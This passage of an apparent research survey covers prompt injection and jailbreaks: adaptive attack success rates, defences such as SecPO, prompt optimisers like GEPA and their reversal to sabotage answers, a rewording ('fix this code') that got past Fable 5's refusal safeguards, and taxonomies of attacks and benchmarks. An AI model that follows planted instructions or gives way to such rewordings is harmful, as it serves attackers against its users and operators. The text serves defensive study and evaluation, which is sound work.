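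Learning, by contrast, raises the attacker's success rate. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports a test at Google DeepMind in which Gemini 4 Argon attacked the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash in 100 scenarios. Starting with no stored strategies, the attacker succeeded in 65% of the scenarios within 150 attempts each. When it could save the strategies that worked and reuse them in later scenarios, it succeeded in 95%.

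A provider that notices the failed attempts can also close the account or update its filter before the next one, which the formula leaves out.

### What the 2025 results leave out

The researchers gave their attacks ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, rather than how much computing that would take. Even so, the median number of attempts in the search tests was modest, between 13 and 110 depending on the model and defence.

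The attacks' access to the target is a bigger limitation. The search program received the target's output after every attempt, along with the confidence score when the target was a classifier. Some of the reinforcement-learning attacks used the target model's probabilities. Real attackers usually get much less feedback, unless they can practise on a close copy of the target.

Most of the defences were research designs tested one at a time, although Model Armor is a Google product. A deployed system may combine several defences with monitoring and limits on what an agent can do. The researchers report that their attacks also got past combinations of classifiers, but they didn't try to break a complete commercial service.

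### How defence builders replied

Chen, Peng and colleagues acknowledged in *SecPO* (October 2026) that adaptive attacks break Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time. Two of them had built both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. A third, Chawin Sitawarin, had worked on StruQ and later run the 2025 search attacks.

They blame two features of Meta-SecAlign's training. It used weak, fixed attacks, and it penalised the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The penalty was meant to keep the model useful, but it applied even to inputs containing an injection, where the original behaviour was exactly the problem. SecPO changes the target:

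P_target(answer | input with injection) = P_original(answer | same input without it).

The developers can calculate the right-hand side during training because they add the injections themselves. They also replaced the fixed attacks with ones that a search had optimised over 240 attempts per example.

They then repeated the 2025 search, with 800 attempts per scenario, on a newer open model. The search broke the undefended model in 65 of the 80 scenarios, the Meta-SecAlign version in 63 and the SecPO version in 7. The SecPO version had been trained on a different search method from the one used in this test, and it stayed about as good at ordinary tasks. This is still a first test by the defence's own designers, who have published the model for others to attack.

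SecPO also depends on the distinction between the two kinds of attack. It assumes that the application labels untrusted data and that the user is honest, so it excludes jailbreaks and direct injection.

Other builders have limited their claims instead. *RAISED* (2026) claims protection only against fixed attacks. It also tested an adaptive attack, but in most cases the attacker never earned any reward and so had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness.

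Their caution is justified, because a weak adaptive test can be as misleading as a fixed list of attacks. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports that a basic adaptive attack broke a Meta-SecAlign model on 5.5% of examples, while an attacker trained by reinforcement learning broke it on 94.0%.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

Later studies have confirmed that the choice of attack matters, but they don't agree on which attack is strongest. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that a black-box tree search succeeded 45.2% of the time on a small open model, compared with 24.1% for GCG. Texts optimised on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5, so an attacker can't always develop attacks on whatever model is available. But in *Claudini* (2026), AI agents designed new optimisation algorithms, and the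 best ones broke the largest Meta-SecAlign model 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the strongest existing algorithm after tuning.

The November 2026 study by Kurakin and colleagues tested more recent models. The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and leaderboards and could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. In each scenario, the goal was to trigger a random, harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring task. This tests whether a model follows instructions found in data when nothing about them is obviously dangerous.

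With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the agents broke these shares of the scenarios:

| Target model | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |

Three weaker Gemini models, used as attackers, never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts, so a developer who tested it only against them would have thought it immune. Recent Gemini models also resist more than 99% of the attacks reused from a public competition, which have in effect become another fixed list.

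These rates may overstate the danger to customers, because a model might refuse a harmful action more readily than a harmless one. Google also switched off the defences that normally surround its models. In a smaller test with those defences on, a different attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, but it had only 25 attempts at each.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks meant to make models reveal secrets. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter outside the model, written in ordinary code, checked each answer before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is easiest to write when the developer knows exactly what must stay secret, and it wouldn't stop an attack that makes an agent book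 the wrong hotel.

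## Ordinary prompt engineering and how it is told apart from an attack

An output filter can protect a known secret regardless of why a user wants it. Many other defences depend on recognising whether a prompt is an attack. This is hard because many of the techniques people use to get better work from a model are also used to break its rules.

### Shared techniques

The travel company's developer could use every technique in this table to improve the hotel assistant. Attackers use them too.

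| Technique | In the travel company's prompt | In an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Play a patient travel agent | Play a character who has no rules |
| Examples | Sample questions with good answers | Invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests |
| Fixed format | Reply with only the hotel's name, price and address | Begin the reply with an agreeable phrase |
| Firm instructions | Never book without check-in dates | Never use the usual refusal wording |

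An honest developer can build a prompt the same way an attacker does, so construction alone doesn't reveal an attack.

Fixed formats can make a measurable difference in ordinary work. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) used an automatic optimiser, GEPA, to write a prompt that told a DeepSeek model to output only its final boxed answer. Accuracy on 250 maths problems rose from 85.2% to 90.8%, and the model answered 30% faster on average. An attacker can use the same kind of instruction to stop a model from adding a warning.

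### Evolving useful prompts

Shelar and Desell, who use evolutionary search with language models to generate toxic prompts, say the method began in ordinary prompt engineering. Two early programs were EvoPrompt, which combined language models with evolutionary algorithms, and Promptbreeder (2023), which was meant to improve itself as well as the prompts. Later optimisers such as *AdaGEPA* (2026) cite both.

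*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name, short for Genetic-Pareto, for improving prompts. In each round, GEPA picks a prompt from a pool and runs it on a few tasks. A language model then reads the full record of those runs, including the reasoning, tool results, scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. The model works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores higher than the original on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger set.

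GEPA chooses which prompts to build on by comparing their scores on each task. It keeps every prompt that leads on at least one task, drops any that another prompt beats across the board, and favours those that lead on the most tasks. This resembles the grid in MAP-Elites, with a task in place of each cell. In a test on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the prompt with the best average.

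The main results with GPT-4.1 Mini, an older OpenAI model, show how much a better prompt can improve performance without changing the model. MIPROv2 was the leading prompt optimiser when GEPA appeared.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 38.0% | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 47.8% | 49.2% | 52.7% |
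| HoVer (checking claims) | 46.3% | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| PUPA (protecting private data when delegating) | 78.6% | 83.4% | 94.5% |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 49.3% | 51.3% | 59.3% |
| LiveBench-Math | 58.2% | 61.8% | 64.1% |
| Average | 53.0% | 58.7% | 65.2% |

On HotpotQA, GEPA turned the developers' one-line instruction to write a search query into a page of advice with examples and prohibitions. For instance, if the first document describes a song and the question is about the album, the model should search for the album.

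GEPA also beat reinforcement learning on five of the six benchmarks with Qwen3 8B. It raised the average score by 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 for reinforcement learning, and needed about 3,900 test runs per benchmark instead of 24,000. A version with crossover scored about one point higher than plain GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini but 2.5 points lower on Qwen3 8B.

Newer work suggests that evolutionary search may not be necessary. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReAPO, an agent that keeps revising a single lineage of prompts instead of a population. It matched or beat GEPA on most of the same benchmarks with between one-seventh and one-half as many test runs. This fits the finding of *The Attacker Moves Second* that the choice of search algorithm probably matters little when a capable model writes the changes. *FAPO* (2026) also usually beat GEPA, but on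 two benchmarks it did so by redesigning the steps around the prompts.

Some reported gains are less reliable than they look. GEPA's ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three more problems solved, because the test has 30 problems. Dumitrescu and colleagues ran each prompt five times and found that random variation could change which optimiser came out ahead.

It's also unclear how well an evolved prompt works on another model. Agrawal and colleagues evolved prompts on Qwen3 8B that raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, which was most of the gain achieved by prompts evolved for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But in both tests in *Beyond the Answer* (2026), handwritten prompts did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than prompts evolved with DeepSeek-V3.2. Attackers have a similar problem, since the attacks Mitra evolved on one generation of Gemma rarely worked on another.

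### The same optimiser in reverse

Agrawal and colleagues also reversed GEPA's scoring, so that prompts scored higher when they made a model fail. The prompts still had to contain everything needed for the task and couldn't contradict the task. GEPA produced a short instruction that mixed ordinary directions with trivia about honey, dolphins and the Nile. With this text in front of each question, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 76% to 10%. In most of its answers, the model copied the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of filling in a number.

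The prompt doesn't ask for anything forbidden, so it isn't a jailbreak. If the travel company's developer added such trivia to the system prompt by accident, it would be bad prompt engineering. If a rival hid it in a web page to sabotage the assistant, it would be an indirect injection, because the assistant would no longer do what the company and its customer had asked.

### Wording

A filter usually has little information besides the text of a prompt. The trivia prompt would probably get past a filter that checks for suspicious wording, because it contains no threats, secrets or orders to ignore earlier instructions.

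Harmless text can also look dangerous. Suppose a student receives an email containing a prompt injection, pastes it into an assistant and asks how the injection works. The student wants an explanation, and quoted text has no authority under OpenAI's ranking of instructions. But a filter that matches known attacks could easily block the student's message because it contains the complete attack.

### Intent

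Intent alone doesn't separate prompt engineering from a jailbreak. The student and the attacker want different things, but a person with good intentions can still carry out a jailbreak. For example, a company might hire a security tester to break into its own network (penetration testing). If the tester asks Claude Fable 5 to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the safeguards should block the request. Anthropic lists penetration testing among high-risk uses and says it expects to block them until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. A tester who disguises the request to get past the block is jailbreaking the model, even though the tester's purpose is lawful.

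Someone with bad intentions can likewise send an ordinary prompt. They could ask a model to fix a program that other people use, then compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a security patch. The model receives the same request that the program's maintainer would send.

Intent is also easy to fake, because a developer can't see it in a prompt and many persuasion attacks consist of inventing a good reason for a harmful request.

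### Authorisation

For high-risk security work, Anthropic says legitimate and harmful use differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Authorisation, unlike intent, can leave evidence, such as a contract or a verified account.

But a person may have one kind of permission and lack another. The tester in the example has the network owner's permission to attack the network, but not Anthropic's permission to get exploits from Fable 5. A user of the hotel assistant needs permission from both the model's provider and the travel company, and permission to attack some other system doesn't replace either.

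Even the provider's permission doesn't turn an attack into prompt engineering. Before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spend thousands of hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. Like the security firm in the hotel example, they were looking for failures, and any success would still have been a jailbreak.

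Prompt engineering can be told apart from an attack by considering both what the provider permits and what result the person wants. This works well when everyone agrees on what the provider permits, but a provider's filters may block requests that its own rules allow. The dispute over Fable 5 began with such a request.

### "Fix this code"

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

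At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive suspending access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, and said the government had provided only verbal evidence of one. It called the jailbreak narrow and "non-universal", and said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling models over such findings would stop almost all new releases.

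The finding came from researchers at Amazon. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She describes the report in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

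Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. In an interview with *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) quotes, she called it "the model working as intended". She also said that Anthropic wasn't paying her. Her account is the most detailed from outside the companies and the government, but she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so few people could check it.

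### The government's case

In his letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the government's formal reason as the fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters story in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He required a licence for any export and threatened criminal and civil penalties. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies.

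David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made the political case on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks argued that any bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon must be serious.

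In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model and that Anthropic had brushed off their concerns. A source close to the company denied this, saying that officials had first called without giving any details and asked Anthropic to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic had never refused to fix a problem.

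In July, a congresswoman asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler defended the order before Congress, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reports.

Lawyers questioned whether the government had chosen the right tool. Customers use these models over the internet, and export experts told Reuters that the regulations don't control remote access. A Harvard Law Review essay also called it odd that the order cited a rule specific to military intelligence uses.

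### Was it a jailbreak?

The three criteria give different answers. "Fix this code" is one of the most ordinary requests a programmer can make, but the researchers were looking for a way past the safeguards, so by intent it was a jailbreak attempt. It would not have been one if a programmer had typed the same words to repair a program.

Anthropic's published rules mostly support Moussouris on authorisation. They list fixing simple or already identified flaws as a benign use that the classifiers aren't meant to block. Finding flaws that other models can also find counts as low-risk, though the classifiers block many such requests as a safety margin.

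In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Under its rules, Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The code may be one of the test scripts that Moussouris describes, since one way to test a repair is to try the original attack on it. Even so, it is harder to excuse than a repaired file because it is much closer to what the safeguards should refuse.

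The seriousness of the jailbreak is a separate question. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result is consistent with Moussouris's description of the code. To support their claim that the technique opened up the full abilities of Mythos, the officials would need an example of something weaker models couldn't do, and none of these accounts contains one.

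Sacks still had a reasonable concern. If a small change of wording can get past a safeguard on easy flaws, it might also work on hard ones, and a test on easy flaws can't rule that out.

### How it ended

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again without a licence, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them.

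Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Anthropic now placed the finding in its mildest category, a *minor* jailbreak, which reaches only the safety margin and not the harmful uses behind it. The company started work on its draft severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

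Neither side fully conceded. The government got a fix for behaviour that Anthropic described as routine defensive work, and Anthropic got its models back without accepting that the jailbreak was serious.

### The cost to harmless users

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that such coding and debugging is the daily work of defence. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, so they are limited to what Fable's filters let through.

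How much this harms defenders is uncertain, because Anthropic's announcement gives a figure for how often the classifier blocks the technique but none for how often it blocks harmless work. Both figures are needed to judge the classifier, since one that blocked everything would block the technique 100% of the time. Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 reduces the harm, since that model could find all the flaws in the Amazon report. Defenders lose more on difficult flaws that only the stronger model could find.

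Two defences described earlier disrupted ordinary use. With the injection detector PIGuard, an agent failed nearly half the ordinary tasks it could otherwise complete, and the crude output filter that Hong and colleagues tested against jailbreaks was even more disruptive.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are usually rare. Suppose 1% of the prompts sent to the hotel assistant are attacks. A detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless prompts. Out of 10,000 prompts, the results would be:

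| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 alarms are real, or about 31%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of prompts that are attacks, c is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless prompts it flags.

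Catching more attacks would barely help. A detector that caught all 100 attacks would still raise 198 false alarms, so only 34% of its alarms would be real. To make half of the alarms real, the travel company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.9%.

On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, 98% of the same detector's alarms would be real. On the open web, the scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite found about one injection per 100,000 web addresses. At that rate, only about one alarm in 2,200 would be real. An agent that visits sites with something to gain from an injection would probably meet more injections than that.

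False alarms also add up over a long task. If a coding agent takes 50 harmless steps and a detector checks each with a 2% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, assuming independent errors. A detector that stops the task at the first alarm would stop most harmless tasks of that length.

One remedy is to have a second detector check only the prompts the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag 81 of the 90 real attacks and only about 4 of the 198 false alarms. About 95% of the remaining alarms would be real, but the two detectors together would miss 19 attacks instead of 10. In practice, two detectors that both judge wording would often make the same mistakes, and both might flag the student's question about the email.

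## Sorting real attacks: rules, mixed cases and gaps

A detector only has to decide whether to block a prompt, but people who repair a system after an attack or choose a dataset for testing it also need to know the type of attack. One attack can belong to several categories, so a useful sorting procedure has to allow more than one label.

### A checklist

Sorting an attack means splitting it into steps and asking every question about each step. The answer to more than one question can be yes for the same step.

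1. Is the person trying to find out which model is answering, or whether it descends from another? If so, the step is fingerprinting.
2. Is the text meant to get something that the model's safety training, or the provider's other safeguards, should refuse? If so, it is a jailbreak.
3. Does attacker text override an instruction from the application or its user? If so, it is a prompt injection, direct or indirect depending on where the text entered.
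4. Did a program breed the text? If so, add evolutionary search.
5. If the first three answers are no, does the person want better results within what the provider and operator allow? If so, it is prompt engineering.

The last question has to wait for the others, because an attacker can use the same techniques as an honest developer.

A text meant to get forbidden content is a jailbreak even if it fails, but an injection has to override an instruction, so a planted line that the model ignores is strictly an attempted injection. Because of this difference, it helps to record whether an attack succeeded separately from its label.

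### A chain with three steps

The checklist can classify the attack from the earlier example. The attacker fingerprints the hotel assistant, uses evolutionary search on a private copy to develop a text, and plants that text on a hotel's web page so that the assistant shows customers forbidden content.

| Step | Fingerprinting | Jailbreak | Injection | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the assistant | Yes | No | Only if a question overrides the system prompt | Only if a program bred the questions |
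| Breeding on the copy | No | Yes, because the fitness function rewards forbidden content | Only if the copy has stand-in instructions to override | Yes |
| The planted text | No | Yes | Yes, indirect | Yes, as the text's origin |

If the planted text only promoted the hotel, the attack would still be a prompt injection but not a jailbreak. If the attacker had written the text by hand, the attack would lose only the evolutionary search label.

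Some real cases don't fit neatly into either direct or indirect injection. Damianakis and Psounis list one from March 2026, called Claudy Day, that affected Anthropic's claude.ai site. An attacker could make a link that filled in the chat box with text the user couldn't see, and the site sent it when the user pressed submit. The text reached the model as the user's own message, so the injection was direct by point of entry. But the user was the victim, as in most indirect attacks. Recording both who wrote the text and where it entered avoids the confusion.

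### Datasets that mix categories

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, looked inside a model for signs that it had drifted from its user's task. They recorded its internal activity after it read the task alone, and again after it read the task with some data, which was either clean or contained an injected task. They used the change between the two recordings as evidence of drift.

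The TaskTracker dataset includes harmful requests among its injected tasks. By the checklist, any request placed in data is an indirect injection, but only the harmful ones are also jailbreaks. A filter can catch one kind and miss the other, so a single score on the whole dataset could mislead.

TaskTracker is also less varied than its size suggests. Damianakis and Psounis removed duplicates from its 321,888 rows and were left with 4,190 distinct attack instructions. It shares 542 templates with another dataset, SEP, which contributed only 544 to their labelled collection, so a developer who reports good results on both has tested many of the same wordings twice.

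*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) poses the opposite problem. It tests agent safety in general, with 2,000 cases covering eight kinds of safety risk, and none of the 16 AI agents tested scored above 60%. Anyone who uses its attack texts as a set of prompt injections will get mostly jailbreaks, because 20 of the 24 templates are prompts such as DAN that target safety training.

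Those 20 templates make the set look far more complete than it is. With them, the set covers all six of PIAtlas's construction classes, but the four genuine injection templates cover only one, plain instruction manipulation.

You can't always label a template from its text alone, either. DAN is just a jailbreak if the model has no other instructions, but it is also a direct injection if it overrides the travel company's rules. If a dataset stores attack texts without the instructions around them, you can't use it to answer the third question on the checklist.

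### An audit of 932 papers

Iyer and colleagues, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, attempted a much larger sort in May 2026. They took 932 papers from a database run by Promptfoo and had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every named attack that works on a finished model. It found 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers. After merging different names for the same attack, the team had 2,521 distinct attacks, which they sorted into a tree of 507 types.

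| Category | Types | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 316 | 1,350 |
| Prompt injection | 47 | 267 |
| Information disclosure | 35 | 84 |
| Service disruption, such as running up the owner's bill | 26 | 103 |
| Decoding manipulation, which interferes with how the model generates text | 6 | 62 |
| Methods for generating attacks | 77 | 492 |

The headline figure of 2,521 includes 161 entries that the team later dropped, mostly because they weren't attacks or were out of scope, and 492 methods of finding attacks. Excluding both groups leaves about 1,870. Of the 507 types, 106 don't appear in any paper in the collection. The team added those from other security literature or its own reasoning.

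The five-to-one ratio of jailbreaks to injections partly reflects how the audit defines them. The audit counts an attack as prompt injection only if it arrives through outside data. Its jailbreaking category has a branch for "instruction hijacking" and another, with 36 types, for abusing an agent's tools and permissions. Under this report's definitions, some of those attacks would be injections.

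The separate category for methods is an improvement on a single list. The audit lists GCG under attack generation and tracks the string it produces, usually called an adversarial suffix, as a separate attack.

### Four targets and six techniques

The team also placed all 507 types in a grid. The rows are what the attacker is after, and the columns are the defence that the attack gets past:

- *Instructional* attacks defeat the ranking of instructions.
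- *Persuasion* defeats the model's training to refuse.
- *Obfuscation* defeats filters on the input.
- *Cross-modal* attacks use images or sound to avoid safeguards built for text.
- *Indirect injection* defeats the boundary between trusted instructions and outside data.
- *Model internals* covers attacks on the model's own workings, such as altering its internal activity while it writes.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
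|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bypass | 78 | 108 | 125 | 53 | 0 | 13 |
| System and tool hijacking | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 | 0 |
| Information exfiltration | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The first two rows differ in what the attack gets the model to do. An attack is a safety bypass if it succeeds when the model outputs harmful text, and hijacking if it succeeds when the model takes an action, such as calling a tool or running code. Getting a model to write malware is therefore a safety bypass, while getting it to run malware is hijacking. The distinction is practical because a content filter can stop harmful text, but stopping harmful actions takes access controls and isolated environments.

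This distinction differs from the one between jailbreaks and injections. Someone who persuades an agent to launch a cyberattack has defeated its safety training, yet the attack counts as hijacking under the rule. The dishonest hotel example shows a gap. Booking the £200 room would be hijacking, but if the assistant only recommends the room, neither row clearly fits, because it has taken no action and written nothing that a content filter would flag as harmful.

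Because each type gets only one cell, the cell for safety bypass by indirect injection is empty, although TaskTracker's harmful requests and the final step of the three-step chain belong there. Iyer and colleagues explain that such an attack has to get past two defences at once, so it usually combines techniques from two columns.

Information exfiltration by indirect injection also has no entries, and the explanation is weaker here. The team calls this a gap in the literature it collected, but EchoLeak stole data this way in 2025, and the audit itself lists two benchmarks that test for it. Most likely, the team filed such attacks under hijacking.

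The one-cell rule also fits methods badly. The grid places each method by what it produces, so GCG goes under safety bypass by obfuscation. AutoDAN goes there too, although it was designed to write readable prose, and Crawford and McClure later used it to produce prompt injections.

### What the benchmarks test

Iyer and colleagues then checked which cells the main benchmarks cover. HarmBench, with 18 attack methods, covers four cells in the safety row, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both cover indirect injection for hijacking and exfiltration. Together the three benchmarks cover 6 of the 24 cells, or 4 if partial coverage doesn't count. Adding three more jailbreak benchmarks doesn't cover any new cells.

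The jailbreak benchmark, HarmBench, has no cells in common with the two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo. A good HarmBench score is therefore no evidence that an agent can resist a planted instruction. The paper says that the three main benchmarks don't overlap at all, but in its table InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells.

The 25% figure comes from counting cells. Counting attack types instead puts coverage at about 80%, because the tested cells are the ones researchers have studied most. The team prefers the lower figure because a neglected threat isn't necessarily a small one. That is reasonable, but counting cells gives a cell with one known attack type the same weight as a cell with 125. Neither percentage measures how much risk the benchmarks miss.

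The bottom row shows the clearest gap. An attack called OverThink made models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while their answers stayed correct. ThinkTrap cut a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. Benchmarks that measure whether an answer is harmful can't detect either attack, because the damage is lost time and added cost.

Some attacks fit none of the five categories. For example, a user who sends a request designed to waste computing power may not be seeking forbidden content, trying to identify the model or overriding anyone's instructions. The answer to each of the first four questions can be no, and the request plainly isn't prompt engineering.

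### One attack under 29 names

GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN under 11 names in 259 papers. A researcher who searches for only one name will miss other work on the same attack and may announce an old technique as new. The audit corrected 33 false claims of novelty.

The reverse problem is just as common. Sixty of the audit's types each cover ten or more different techniques, and the largest, for altered images, covers 126. Another type holds 25 attacks that combine evolutionary search with language models. The team suggests splitting it into genetic algorithms, mutation, crossover and tournament selection, but an ordinary genetic algorithm can use the last three together.

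Even the broad terms vary in meaning. The audit's introduction calls prompt engineering an "attack vehicle", and an earlier Palo Alto Networks report uses the term for one of its four groups of attack technique. Used this way, the term covers any skilful wording, with or without permission.

### How sharp are the boundaries?

If the categories are clear, two people should sort the same attack the same way. Two experts independently reviewed 115 of the audit's attacks, and a second language model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-sorted 200.

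| Level of detail | Two experts | Two language models |
|---|---|---|
| Target (4 options) | Not reported | 94.5% |
| Grid cell (24 options) | 86.1% | 80.5% |
| Exact type (507 options) | 70.4% | 63.0% |

Agreement falls as the labels become finer, partly because more options leave more room to disagree. After a correction for chance, the experts' agreement is still 0.84 out of 1 for cells and 0.70 for types. But the experts were checking labels that Gemini had already proposed, which probably made their answers more similar. One accepted 92% of the proposals and the other 72%.

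The experts chose different cells for 6 of the 15 information disclosure attacks. One was the theft of documents that an application had retrieved, which could count as hijacking the system or as leaking information. The two language models disagreed about whether an attack was a safety bypass or hijacking in only 6 of 200 cases, so the rule about output and action seems fairly easy to apply, even if it has gaps.

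PIAtlas has a similar pattern. One of its creators labelled 300 texts by hand, and the model chose exactly the same classes for 87% of them but exactly the same techniques for only 56%. Broad labels are safer for comparing studies, and a claim about one narrow technique needs to be checked against the underlying texts.

### 1,488 categories from 44 schemes

Damianakis and Psounis collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels, and tried to place each one in PIAtlas. They matched 779 to at least one of their six construction classes. The other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal, how the text arrives, the search method or the stage of an attack.

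Nearly half of the existing vocabulary therefore isn't about how attack texts are built, and many schemes mix several kinds of property in one list. In the audit, for example, three of the six columns (instructional, persuasion and obfuscation) correspond to ways of building a text. The others describe a delivery route, a medium and a kind of access to the model.

None of the 1,488 categories required a seventh class, which the pair offer as evidence that six are enough. This evidence is limited because they did the matching themselves and could class an awkward category as belonging to another kind of property. The mapping is more persuasive about what earlier schemes leave out. Only 8 of the 29 schemes in their main comparison have a category for structural spoofing, and NIST's and OWASP's do not, although three quarters of the sampled competition texts used it.

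### What each scheme shows and hides

In a third design, Hong and colleagues sort jailbreaks by the attacker's access, the technique and the weakness in the model. They give each method every label that applies, because a single dominant label would hide combinations.

| Scheme | What a user can see | What it hides | Where fingerprinting goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checklist | Goal, overridden instructions, origin and permission | How the text is built, and attacks that only waste resources | Its own category |
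| Grid of Iyer and colleagues | The target, the failed defence and untested combinations | Attacks that belong in two cells | Information exfiltration |
| PIAtlas, by Damianakis and Psounis | How an injected text is built, including combinations | Goal, delivery and search method | Outside the scheme, as a goal |
| Hong and colleagues | Access, technique and weakness together | Injections that ask for nothing harmful | No category |

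The audit's tree of types puts fingerprinting under "probing and reconnaissance", a branch of information disclosure, and cites LLMmap. It defines information disclosure as the unauthorised extraction of non-public data. That definition fits the travel company's competitor, but not a customer checking for fraud or an owner looking for copies.

PIAtlas can still describe some fingerprinting questions. For example, it can classify how an instruction to disregard the system prompt is built. It does not cover an ordinary travel question whose answer happens to identify the model.

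### From a label to a repair

A label is useful if it helps get a report to someone who can act on it. For the three-step chain, the jailbreak label points to the model's provider, and the injection label points to the travel company as well. The evolutionary search label doesn't identify anyone who can fix the problem, but it gives the provider and the travel company a reason to block more than the one text.

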